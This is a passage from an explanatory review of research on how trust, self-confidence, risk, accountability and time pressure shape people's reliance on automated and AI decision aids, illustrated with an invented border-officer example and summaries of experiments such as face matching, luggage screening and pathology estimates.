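| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use it | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow presents this as a jump in trust from 31 per cent to more than 87 per cent in a year, but the two figures are not comparable. The answer options changed, and the higher figure includes everyone who trusts AI only for trivial work or only after checking it. Our World in Data adds that respondents are not a random sample of programmers and that the 2026 survey also reworded its question about use.

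In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they used AI for at least an hour a day. By the same arithmetic as before, more than half of all respondents must use it that much while either trusting it only for easily verified or low-risk work or not trusting it for most tasks. This makes sense for a programmer, who can ask for code, run it and throw it away if it fails, so she has little need to trust the tool beforehand. The surveys count her as a user whether she accepts the code unread or rewrites every line. They therefore show that people will use a tool they distrust, but not that they accept its output unchecked.

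Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described something similar. They said they trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often because it was always available and they could ask it things in private. Conversely, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but that neither changed what they did when their choices affected their pay.

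### What imprecise measures can hide

Researchers who think that trust matters have good reasons not to take a correlation of .15 at face value. One is that imprecise measures shrink correlations. A questionnaire filled in on a bad day doesn't fully capture how much someone trusts a program, and a handful of decisions doesn't fully capture how often she relies on it. How much a correlation shrinks depends on the reliability of each measure in the statistical sense, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. A standard formula estimates what perfect measures would have shown:

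Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the use measure)

If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of .8 and the measure of use .5, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of .15 to .15 ÷ √(.8 × .5), or about .24. Trust would then account for about 6 per cent of the variance in use instead of 2. In the health study, the trust scale had a reliability of .94, but each person made only one choice that could count as reliance. If that choice had a reliability of .5, the same correction would raise the correlation from .35 to .51.

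The .5 is an assumption in both cases, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on it. Even so, the correction can't turn every weak correlation into a strong one. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of .8, raising .15 to .50 would require the measure of use to have a reliability of only .11, which would make it almost pure noise. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but people who rate their trust just after deciding may adjust the rating to fit the decision. A supervisor who wants to predict which officers will overrely has only the imprecise questionnaire to work with, so the uncorrected figure is the relevant one for her.

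Some of the imprecision may come from scoring trust as a single quantity. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) found that a questionnaire designed to give one score measured two separate things, trust and distrust. Kopka and colleagues also measured them separately, and trust predicted switching better than distrust did. Combining the two into one total, as Ranes and colleagues did with the aviators' ratings, could make any link between trust and behavior look weaker.

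The experiments may also understate the role of trust at a real border desk, because most laboratory tasks involve little risk. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that an aid's errors affect people's behaviour through trust only when people face an obvious choice and run some risk by depending on the aid. The health study does not fit this view well, because it found one of the higher correlations even though its participants made decisions about imaginary patients and risked nothing themselves.

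### Differences between people and changes within a person

A more fundamental reply is that a correlation across people shows whether officers with more trust in the program also use it more, while Lee and See's account is mainly about what happens when one officer's trust rises or falls. These two relationships can be very different, as an invented example with three officers shows. Each officer rates her trust out of 10, and "use" is the share of disputed pairs on which she follows the program.

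| | After a bad week | After an ordinary week | After a good week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | trust 2, use 50% | trust 4, use 70% | trust 6, use 90% |
| Emma | trust 4, use 20% | trust 6, use 40% | trust 8, use 60% |
| Farah | trust 6, use 50% | trust 8, use 70% | trust 10, use 90% |

In any one week, the correlation between trust and use across the three officers is zero. Farah trusts the program far more than Dana does but uses it just as much, and Emma, whose trust is between theirs, uses it least. But each officer's use rises by 10 percentage points for every point her own trust rises. A researcher who surveyed the officers only once would conclude that trust doesn't matter. After following them for three weeks, the researcher could predict every number in the table from each officer's usual level of use and the changes in her trust.

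People may differ in this way because they read the rating scale differently, so one officer's 8 may be another's 6. They also differ in skill and in how much they mind making a mistake, and these differences affect their use of the automation but not their trust in it.

A model fitted over time can explain most of the variance in use even though trust scores explain almost none of it across people. Lee and Moray's time-series model did so partly by including each operator's previous use and individual bias. For their 1992 experiment with the same kind of simulated plant, Patton lists correlations across people of −.17, −.18 and −.23 between trust and use.

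In such a model, terms for a person's habits can explain much of the variance in use without any measure of trust. In the example, the officers' usual levels of use alone account for 43 per cent of it.

The aviators in the Army study rated their trust after each of four trials, so the study could have detected an effect of changes in a person's trust. It found no link between these ratings and their use of the automation, but its small sample and short trials make this weak evidence against an effect. The experiments on reliability support the reply more strongly, because trust and use moved in the same direction when the aid's performance changed. Several of these experiments, by Chancey, Hussein and their colleagues, also found that trust statistically mediated the effect of reliability on use, meaning that reliability appeared to affect use partly by changing trust.

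Those results have another possible explanation. An officer who sees the program make three mistakes in a morning may trust it less and also decide that checking is more worthwhile, and the second alone could change her behaviour. Patton mentions one experiment, by Bowden and colleagues, that varied what people believed about an aid's reliability instead of its actual reliability, and trust and use again changed together. This rules out the errors themselves as the cause, but it doesn't separate trust from an estimate of how often the aid is right, because what people heard about the aid would have changed both.

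## What besides trust decides whether advice is used

Trust explains less than half of the variation in use, even after correcting for imprecise measures. Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 that automation use is hard to predict because the factors that influence it interact and people differ so much. Any of these factors could change how much the officer trusts the program, whether she intends to use it, or whether she does what she intended. A trust questionnaire would detect only a change in trust.

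### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray's rule that the use of automation depends on trust minus self-confidence came from small groups of operators. Patton tested it with 155 students and analyzed the data from 150. The students ran a simulated warehouse, where they dispatched trucks as the trucks filled while also matching package barcodes. An aid told them when to dispatch a truck and was right 13 times out of 15. After working both with and without the aid, they chose whether to have it for the next block. They later chose again at another level of difficulty.

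Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once and lowest among those who chose it both times. Trust differed only between the students who never chose it and everyone else. In a second experiment with 50 people, however, use correlated with trust at .25 and with trust minus self-confidence at .27, so taking self-confidence into account barely strengthened the correlation. In both experiments people gave these ratings after choosing, and turning down help may have led them to rate themselves as more confident.

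Self-confidence probably acts mainly on intention, as Lee and See suppose, but it may also affect trust. In the navigation study that Lee and See cite, drivers lost more trust in a faulty aid when they knew the city. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test, answering before and after they saw an aid's recommendation. When the aid erred, they lost somewhat more trust if their first answer had been right, though the difference was only marginally significant. If an officer's opinion of her own skill affects her opinion of the program, subtracting one from the other doesn't fully separate them.

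Students who began the warehouse task by hand later chose the aid more often than those who began with it, though the difference only just reached significance (p = .04). Self-confidence doesn't easily explain this. Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that starting by hand makes people more self-confident, which should make them use an aid less. In Patton's experiment, the gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups, at 1.00 and 1.03 points on a ten-point scale. She suggests that people who have first managed without an aid can see more clearly what it does for them. That would fit the cost-benefit view, but she did not ask the students how much they thought the aid helped.

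### Whether people can tell how much an aid helps

Self-confidence is often a poor guide because it doesn't match people's skill. Riley, whose 1995 work Patton describes, found that self-confidence influenced people's use of automation but was a poor measure of their competence. Their accuracy when working by hand was unrelated to how much they used the automation. In the warehouse, harder barcodes cut students' accuracy at dispatching trucks from 63 to 57 per cent, but their confidence in dispatching them by hand did not detectably change.

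Patton's second experiment tested whether people use an aid more when it helps them more. Participants steered a ship and had to work out which of 5 to 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing it. They did 16 trials alone and 16 with an aid, then chose whether to switch it on in each of 8 more. The aid raised their accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent. But the correlation between how much a person had gained from the aid and how often they later used it was only .20 and not significant. The correlation between unaided accuracy and later use was .007.

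With 50 people, the true correlation for gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −.08 to .45. Sixteen trials of each kind also give only a rough measure of what a person gained, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit view if that view requires people to know what an aid is worth to them. Participants learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not whether the aid had been right. They may have weighed costs and benefits sensibly but estimated the benefit badly. Testing this would require asking them for that estimate before they chose.

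### Perceived risk

In a virtual-reality experiment, 65 people played operators on another planet who had to walk along a ramp to restart frozen equipment. Before each walk, they diagnosed the state of the atmosphere and applied a matching protective coating to the ramp. If the coating was wrong, the ramp cracked and they could fall half a metre in some blocks and 70 metres in others. An aid gave 34 of them a complete diagnosis, which they could check by opening instrument readings. For the other 31, the aid only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to open some readings.

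People with the complete diagnosis checked more of the readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, but their trust in the aid did not differ. Risk therefore seems to affect intention. The aid was always right, so differences in the errors people saw cannot explain the result. The cost-benefit view predicts it, because missing an error matters more when a fall would be worse. Lee and See's account also allows for it, since they list perceived risk among the influences on intention. These people evidently had attention to spare for checking, but their only other task was to listen for their own operator number, so the result hardly tests the load view.

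The effect of risk was small and only just significant. The researchers also excluded three people who never opened a reading at either height, and including them would have weakened the effect.

Other experiments on the effect of risk have had conflicting results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on a route planner when the route was more dangerous, while Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that higher risk made people rely more on an automated tool. In the second experiment, a human adviser also recommended routes, and under high risk the adviser's route always contradicted the record of earlier attacks, which gave people a good reason to prefer the tool. Sato and colleagues (2020) threatened to make people repeat the experiment if they did badly, and found no overall effect on trust, attention or performance. Higher stakes may make people look for the safest option,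 which could be checking the program, ignoring it or following it.

Risk may also strengthen the link between trust and behaviour. In a 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues, trust helped explain the effect of an aid's reliability on compliance, but only when people believed that poor performance would prolong the session. This fits the view that trust guides reliance when people have something to lose.

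### Freedom to decide

An employer's order to enter the program's answer affects the step from intention to action, and its importance is consistent with all three views. In the virtual-reality experiment, the task limited people's freedom in a less obvious way. People who needed the instrument readings to finish it opened as many at half a metre as at 70 metres. Risk affected how much people checked only when they could have skipped checking.

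Freedom to choose might also make people use automation for longer once it is on. Ranes and colleagues found that switching the automation on unprompted was more strongly linked to the share of time it stayed on (coefficient 0.31) than switching it on after a prompt (0.19). They take this as a sign that control over the decision matters to aviators.

A simpler explanation is that prompted aviators may have had less of the five-minute trial left when they responded, because prompts appeared only after their performance had fallen below a threshold. Those who switched the automation on unprompted may also have already wanted it more. To test whether the choice itself matters, an experimenter would have to start the automation at the same moment for everyone and let only some people make the decision.

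### Accountability

Figures in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, count against the explanation that students followed wrong prompts in the simulated flight task because they thought the aid was almost never wrong. Eighty students did the task, half of them with an aid that failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave 6 wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events and followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same 6 events.

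Afterwards the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Excessive trust is therefore a poor explanation for their errors. The errors are also hard to explain on the cost-benefit view, because students who rated the aid so low should have thought it worthwhile to glance at a gauge. However, they also had to keep a moving target centred at the same time.

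In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The students must therefore have had some attention they could redirect to checking, which counts against the idea that they had run out of it. The result fits the cost-benefit view, since accountability makes the consequences of a mistake worse for the student. It also fits Chaiken's model, in which motivated people examine the evidence more carefully. Accountability probably affected the students' intention to accept the advice unchecked, since the aid had not changed.

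In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. The evidence that accountability helps is therefore reasonable for students and weak for professionals. The personnel-selection experiment that Romeo and Conti describe also found no clear benefit from stressing responsibility.

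### Who gives the advice

People can give advice more weight just because they think it comes from an AI system. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an experiment in which participants' decisions affected their own pay and other people. Knowing that an AI had produced the advice was enough to make participants overrely on it, even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This overreliance often left them and others worse off.

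The experiment provides good evidence that the label changes behaviour, but weaker evidence of how. The label may raise trust, or it may make people feel less responsible for a bad decision. The cost-benefit view can explain the result if participants thought the AI knew something they didn't, but by itself it doesn't predict that people will set aside contrary evidence.

Labelling advice as automated doesn't always make people more likely to use it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rejected help from automated aids more often than help from human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. One proposed reason is the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be nearly flawless and so judge their errors harshly. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that some research supports this idea but more recent research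 contradicts it.

People may also have to choose between two advisers. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked participants to screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The two advisers sometimes disagreed, and participants often ignored both. Among those who did use advice, people who liked the automation more than the human relied on it more and more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted whose advice they followed.

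This partly fits Hoff and Bashir's expectation that attitudes matter most when a situation is new. But the attitude that mattered was liking, and an officer may like using a program without trusting it to compare faces well.

### Stress and motivation

Stress can come from a threat or from being judged, even when the task is easy. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. They also offered some participants money to do well. Everyone then learned to predict a pattern with advice from two AI partners that alternated every ten rounds. One partner was much more reliable than the other.

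Money had a stronger effect than stress on whether people relied on the reliable partner, but neither had much effect on reliance on the unreliable one. Because the experimenters assigned both conditions at random, the results are unlikely to come from differences between the people in each group. An effect of money fits the cost-benefit view, but Chaiken's model also includes motivation. Stress and money probably both affect intention, though a change in trust could also explain the results.

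People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially when the advice came from the reliable partner. McGuire and Bernkopf conclude that going against a reliable partner takes more deliberate thought. The load view would predict this if accepting advice is the easy default. But people may also have been slow because they rejected advice mainly on hard rounds, where any decision would take longer. The slowest decisions came from people who were both under high stress and motivated by money, so stress did not prevent careful thought in this experiment.

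### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Most of these experiments leave people little choice about how to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. People could check the answers by questioning the chatbot, clicking a web-search button or consulting any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Participants earned an extra 10 pence for each question they answered correctly.

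Most people checked either every answer or none, with 82 participants opening ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none and only 54 for some. The table shows how several factors were related to checking and to accepting wrong answers, on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. A positive number means the behaviour was more frequent, and numbers in brackets were not statistically significant. The figures for trust and difficulty are for a difference of one standard deviation.

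| | Questioned the chatbot | Opened another AI source | Opened an ordinary web page | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted chatbots more | 0.99 | −1.18 | −2.72 | 0.71 |
| Thought the question was harder for the chatbot | (0.23) | (0.20) | 0.41 | −1.87 |
| Had a chatbot with a warm, friendly style | (−0.72) | (0.24) | (−0.59) | 0.72 |
| Received a correct answer | (−0.20) | (−0.13) | (0.02) | does not apply |

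People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a web page. A rough calculation from the model suggests that trust accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people in how likely they were to open one. That is a larger share than most correlations between trust and use imply. But participants rated their trust only after the last question, and those who had checked were more likely to have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, which may have lowered their trust.

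There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers, so they apparently could not tell which ones needed checking. The cost-benefit view can therefore explain the all-or-nothing pattern, because a person should make the same choice each time if every answer seems equally likely to be wrong and takes about the same effort to check. Fixed habits could also explain the pattern, and Yazan and colleagues interpret it as a personal tendency that has little to do with the particular question.

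Believing that a question was hard for the chatbot comes closer to judging a single answer. This belief made people somewhat more likely to open a web page and much less likely to agree with a wrong answer. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer had a reason to call the question hard.

The chatbot's warm style did not detectably change how often people checked other sources, but it made them agree more with wrong answers. The style may therefore have influenced how they judged an answer, whether or not they had checked. The effect on agreement was not significant for correct and incorrect answers combined (p = .077), so it needs replication.

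Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate, although consulting other AI sources did. Yazan and colleagues chose the questions because search results on them were confusing or contradictory. In terms of the checking rule, a web search had a low chance of correcting an error, so the 63 people who never opened an ordinary web page may have lost little. They also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, so people who never check were probably more common among those recruited than among the 199 analysed.

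## What time pressure does to reliance

When the queue grows, the officer has less time to look at each pair of faces and less time to question the program's answer. The shorter look makes her own judgement worse, so she disagrees with the program more often and has more chances to give way to it. Having less time to question the answer may also make her more likely to give way in each disagreement. Either effect leads her to change more of her answers to match the program, so the meaning of a result depends on whether the experimenter limited the time to view the evidence, to respond, or to finish a whole set of cases.

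### A shorter look at the faces

In their face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues limited only the viewing time, to 2, 5 or 10 seconds per pair. The 129 participants judged 26 pairs at each limit, both before and after seeing the system's answer, and said each time how sure they were. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system would be right on 92.3 per cent of the pairs. The 10-second limit puts hardly any pressure on people, who usually take 5 or 6 seconds per pair when they have no time limit.

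| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Decisions changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

The first row follows from the published averages for first and final answers combined. People changed significantly more decisions at 2 seconds than at 10, and almost every change was to the system's answer. The system also improved their accuracy more at 2 seconds (by 14.8 percentage points) than at 10 (by 12.2). But their final accuracy stayed between 78 and 80 per cent under all three limits. They could have scored 92.3 per cent by accepting every answer the system gave, so even under the shortest limit they lost accuracy by overruling it too often.

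The system was wrong on only two pairs under each time limit. On those pairs, its advice made people less accurate at every limit, and the drop was not significantly larger at 2 seconds. This is weak evidence that time pressure leaves overreliance unchanged. The test compared the percentage points lost, but the published figures imply that fewer people's first answers were right at 2 seconds. The last row of the table therefore shows the loss as a share of the right first answers. By this measure, people seem to have given up right answers more readily at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, but two pairs per limit are too few to be sure.

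Hua and colleagues had preregistered an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The results pointed the same way, but the effects were not significant despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that people had done too well unaided for the system to help much, so they chose a harder test. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that viewing time may have an effect only when the task is hard enough for a short look to hurt performance.

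### Worse judgement or more deference

A change in how often people switch to the aid's answer need not mean a change in their attitude to it. Suppose the officer's program is right on 92 pairs in 100, and she is right on 80 when she has plenty of time and on 65 when she is rushed. If the two make their mistakes independently, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

Disagreements per 100 pairs = 92 × (1 − her accuracy) + 8 × her accuracy

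Unhurried: 92 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.80 = 24.8

Rushed: 92 × 0.35 + 8 × 0.65 = 37.4

If she gives way in half of the disagreements, she changes about 12 answers in 100 when unhurried and 19 when rushed, although she is no more willing to defer. The switch rate stays at 50 per cent because it counts only the cases where she and the program first disagreed.

The same calculation gives a rough switch rate for the face-matching experiment. People and the system should have disagreed on about 39 per cent of pairs at 2 seconds and 35 per cent at 10 seconds. People changed 17.7 and 14.8 per cent of their decisions, which gives switch rates of 45 and 42 per cent. If the rate had stayed at 42 per cent, they would have changed 16.5 per cent of their decisions at 2 seconds. Extra disagreements would then account for somewhat more than half of the rise from 14.8 to 17.7 per cent, and a greater readiness to defer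 would account for the rest. People probably did worse than usual on the pairs that the system got wrong. Allowing for that, the switch rates are nearer 49 and 45 per cent, and the two causes contribute about equally.

Even a higher switch rate doesn't prove that hurry makes people defer for its own sake, because a short look may leave them less sure of what they saw. Confidence had a large effect in this experiment. From the published counts, people who said they were guessing switched in at least 59 per cent of their disagreements with the system, while those who said "definitely" switched in at most 33 per cent. People also followed wrong advice about as often as right advice at each level of confidence, as shares of all the trials at that level:

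| First answer | Changed when the system was right | Changed when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 33% |
| "Probably" | 16% | 15.4% |
| "Definitely" | 6.7% | 6.7% |

To isolate readiness to defer, an experimenter should therefore compare switch rates at the same level of confidence. A better design would show everyone the same evidence for the same length of time and limit only the time they have after the advice appears.

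### Less time after the advice

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time limit for giving a first answer to each problem and the time limit for weighing the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. Participants did a spatial reasoning task and estimated counts.

People followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision, the opposite of what most accounts of time pressure would suggest. The effect of the time they had before their first answer depended on the task.

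One explanation is that hurried people stay with the first answer they have, so the effect of time pressure would depend on whether the advice comes before or after they form their own view. Cao and colleagues found that people generally tended to keep their first answers. Keeping an answer takes no time, while changing it means thinking about the AI's suggestion. The wish to save effort would then make people rely on the aid less, as it did for some of the helicopter pilots who left their autopilot off. When the advice comes before people have formed a view, the first answer they have is the aid's, and time pressure should make them follow it more.

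The face-matching experiment can't test this idea because it set no time limit for the final answer. Experiments that show people the advice first are more informative.

### A countdown on each case

In one such experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, a task they do in their jobs. Each judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

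The researchers used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

Reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Reliance averaged .48 without the countdown and .54 with it, a significant difference (p = .017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same figures, .49 and .55, but they appear to come from the same experiment, so they are not independent confirmation. Confidence hardly differed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

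A rise of .06 is small, and part of it may be unrelated to the AI. The formula counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's advice. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30 per cent in the first round. Two weeks later she ignores the AI's estimate of 50 per cent and estimates 20. Her score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or .25, whereas the usual weight of advice would be −.5. If hurried estimates vary more between rounds, the score can rise under time pressure even if no one defers more to the AI.

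Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted the final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from .41 to .48 and the weight of the person's own estimate fell from .57 to .50. This analysis accounts for direction but has a similar weakness. The AI's figure and the pathologist's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the picture, so the AI's figure helps to predict that estimate even if the pathologist ignored it. It helps more if the pathologist's first estimate was hasty and therefore a poorer guide. A group that repeated the task without AI after two weeks would show how much of the apparent reliance arises this way.

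Time pressure did not change how often people who were on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold when estimating alone ended up on the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and the same number without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the errors in each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so with only 19 cases in each, the difference could easily be chance.

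#### Searching for targets

Earlier visual search experiments found a stronger effect. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when it was highly reliable and worsened performance when it was unreliable.

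The extra disagreements that complicate the face-matching result can't explain this improvement. If people are equally likely to accept the aid's answer in every disagreement, a fall in their own accuracy can only lower the final score, however good the aid is. A hurried team can do better than an unhurried one only if people become more willing to accept the aid's answer, or at least better at choosing when to accept it.

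*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did at least as well as the aid alone. The paper suggests that pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. Someone who can spot the target at a glance gains little by relying on the aid instead of searching.

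Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, looked for the same effect in airport screening and mostly did not find it. They gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they had inspected. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time gave its result before the image appeared.

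Accuracy was 90.4 per cent when people had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5. Both time pressure and the aid made people stop searching sooner when a bag contained no weapon. But the aid made no more difference under high pressure than under low pressure on any measure, so the experiment provided no evidence that hurried people depended on it more.

Rieger and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to rely on the aid. The aid in their own study was only moderately reliable. The task was also easy enough that people did slightly better without the aid (88.3 per cent) than with it (86.3), so it made sense not to rely on it.

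The last reason fits the people who had 10 seconds better than those who had 5. On a measure of how well someone tells dangerous bags from safe ones, the aid alone scored 2.59. People with 10 seconds scored 2.81, but those with 5 seconds scored only 1.96. The group with less time could therefore have scored higher by relying on the aid more.

The exclusions may also have removed some reliance from the data. The researchers excluded three people, all from the 5-second group, who in the second half of the experiment either never responded or never uncovered any of the image before deciding. Anyone who simply copied the aid would also have decided without uncovering the image. With only 45 people left, a few such cases could affect the results.

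#### Before or after one's own inspection

A year earlier, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had tested giving advice before and after people inspected each X-ray themselves, with inspection limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Time pressure lowered performance among people who had no aid. It lowered performance among people who had one only when the advice came before their own inspection.

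This doesn't fit well with the idea that hurried people stay with whatever answer came first. If they did, a highly reliable aid should have protected them from the effects of time pressure when its advice came first, but it didn't. The protection in the other experiment resembles the face-matching result, in which people saw the evidence briefly, formed a poor first impression and then used the system's advice to correct some of it. Still, both experiments measured performance, which is only indirect evidence of how often people followed the advice. Neither found that time pressure improved performance, although it had in the drone task.

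In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey later had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made unaided people perform worse but did no detectable harm to people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. The researchers take this to mean that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. That is plausible for the effect of the aid, but the effect of pressure is harder to interpret, because a deadline shortens anyone's search, with or without an aid. As in the face-matching experiment, people with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were still overruling correct advice, even under time pressure.

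Together, these experiments make it likely that a tight enough deadline increases reliance on a good aid in a hard search task. They give little reason to expect the same effect from a mild deadline in a task that people do well without the aid.

### A limit on the whole job

Real deadlines rarely limit people to a 2-second look. Hua and colleagues cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting. Earlier face-matching research without an automated aid suggests that a time limit on the whole set of cases may do more harm than a fixed limit on each one. Hua and colleagues recommend testing this with an aid.

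*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation. Participants played doctors who had to prescribe medicine to as many sick aliens as possible, working out each case from a list of symptoms and rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a workable but second-best one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the case, and others only after giving their own answer.

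The pressure came from two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. People could ignore the second timer, which only turned red and went into negative numbers when time ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Those who saw the advice first accepted flawed recommendations 51 per cent of the time without timers and 56 per cent with them, not a significant difference (p = .13). But people who had worked with timers kept up the same pace after the timers were removed, so the blocks without timers were a poor comparison. An officer who has learned to hurry during the summer rush may likewise keep hurrying after it ends.

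The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without:

| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Score, without → with timers | Flawed advice followed, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | .66 → .51 | does not apply |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | .77 → .74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79 → 55 | .79 → .76 | 36% → 44% |
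| Random mix of the three | 76 → 54 | .73 → .73 | 50% → 44% |

A score of 1 means always choosing the best medicine, and a second-best choice counts as half. Everyone had the same 20 minutes, so showing people the time was enough to make them work much faster. Among those who saw the advice first, showing the time also raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = .008), the clearest evidence from these experiments that time pressure increases overreliance on AI advice. The rise was smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice, which fits the idea that people in a hurry favour the answer already in front of them.

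The 18 points probably overstate the change, because Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched a flawed recommendation, including those that people would have given anyway. If the officer ignored the program completely, she would still match about 20 per cent of its errors when unhurried and 35 per cent when rushed, because she makes more mistakes herself. Such matches are less likely with five medicines to choose from. But a hurried person may well settle for any medicine that works, and half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that worked but were not the best. The people without AI became much less accurate under the timers, so they must have been choosing more second-best or wrong medicines. Comparing their choices with the AI's flawed recommendations on the same puzzles would show how much of the rise was coincidence.

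The extra reliance lowered scores only slightly. When the advice came first, people under the timers nearly halved their time per puzzle and lost only .03 points of score, while people without AI lost .15. Some people lost more than others, though. Those who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without timers. In an exploratory analysis of people who worked under the timers with mixed kinds of help, the half more prone to overreliance scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. Requiring everyone to answer first would therefore slow down people who gain little accuracy from it.

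People may also respond to a deadline by asking for help more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and changed the timing requirements towards the end. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, but there was no significant shift in how they solved the problem. A change of plan creates more planning, so more requests for help need not mean that people examined each proposal less carefully.

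#### When there is time to spare

A study by Jiayin Zhi at the University of Chicago, presented in 2026, suggests that giving people more time may not get them to think for themselves if they have AI from the start. According to Fu's report on the study for the university, participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. People in pilot studies had needed about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a language model throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

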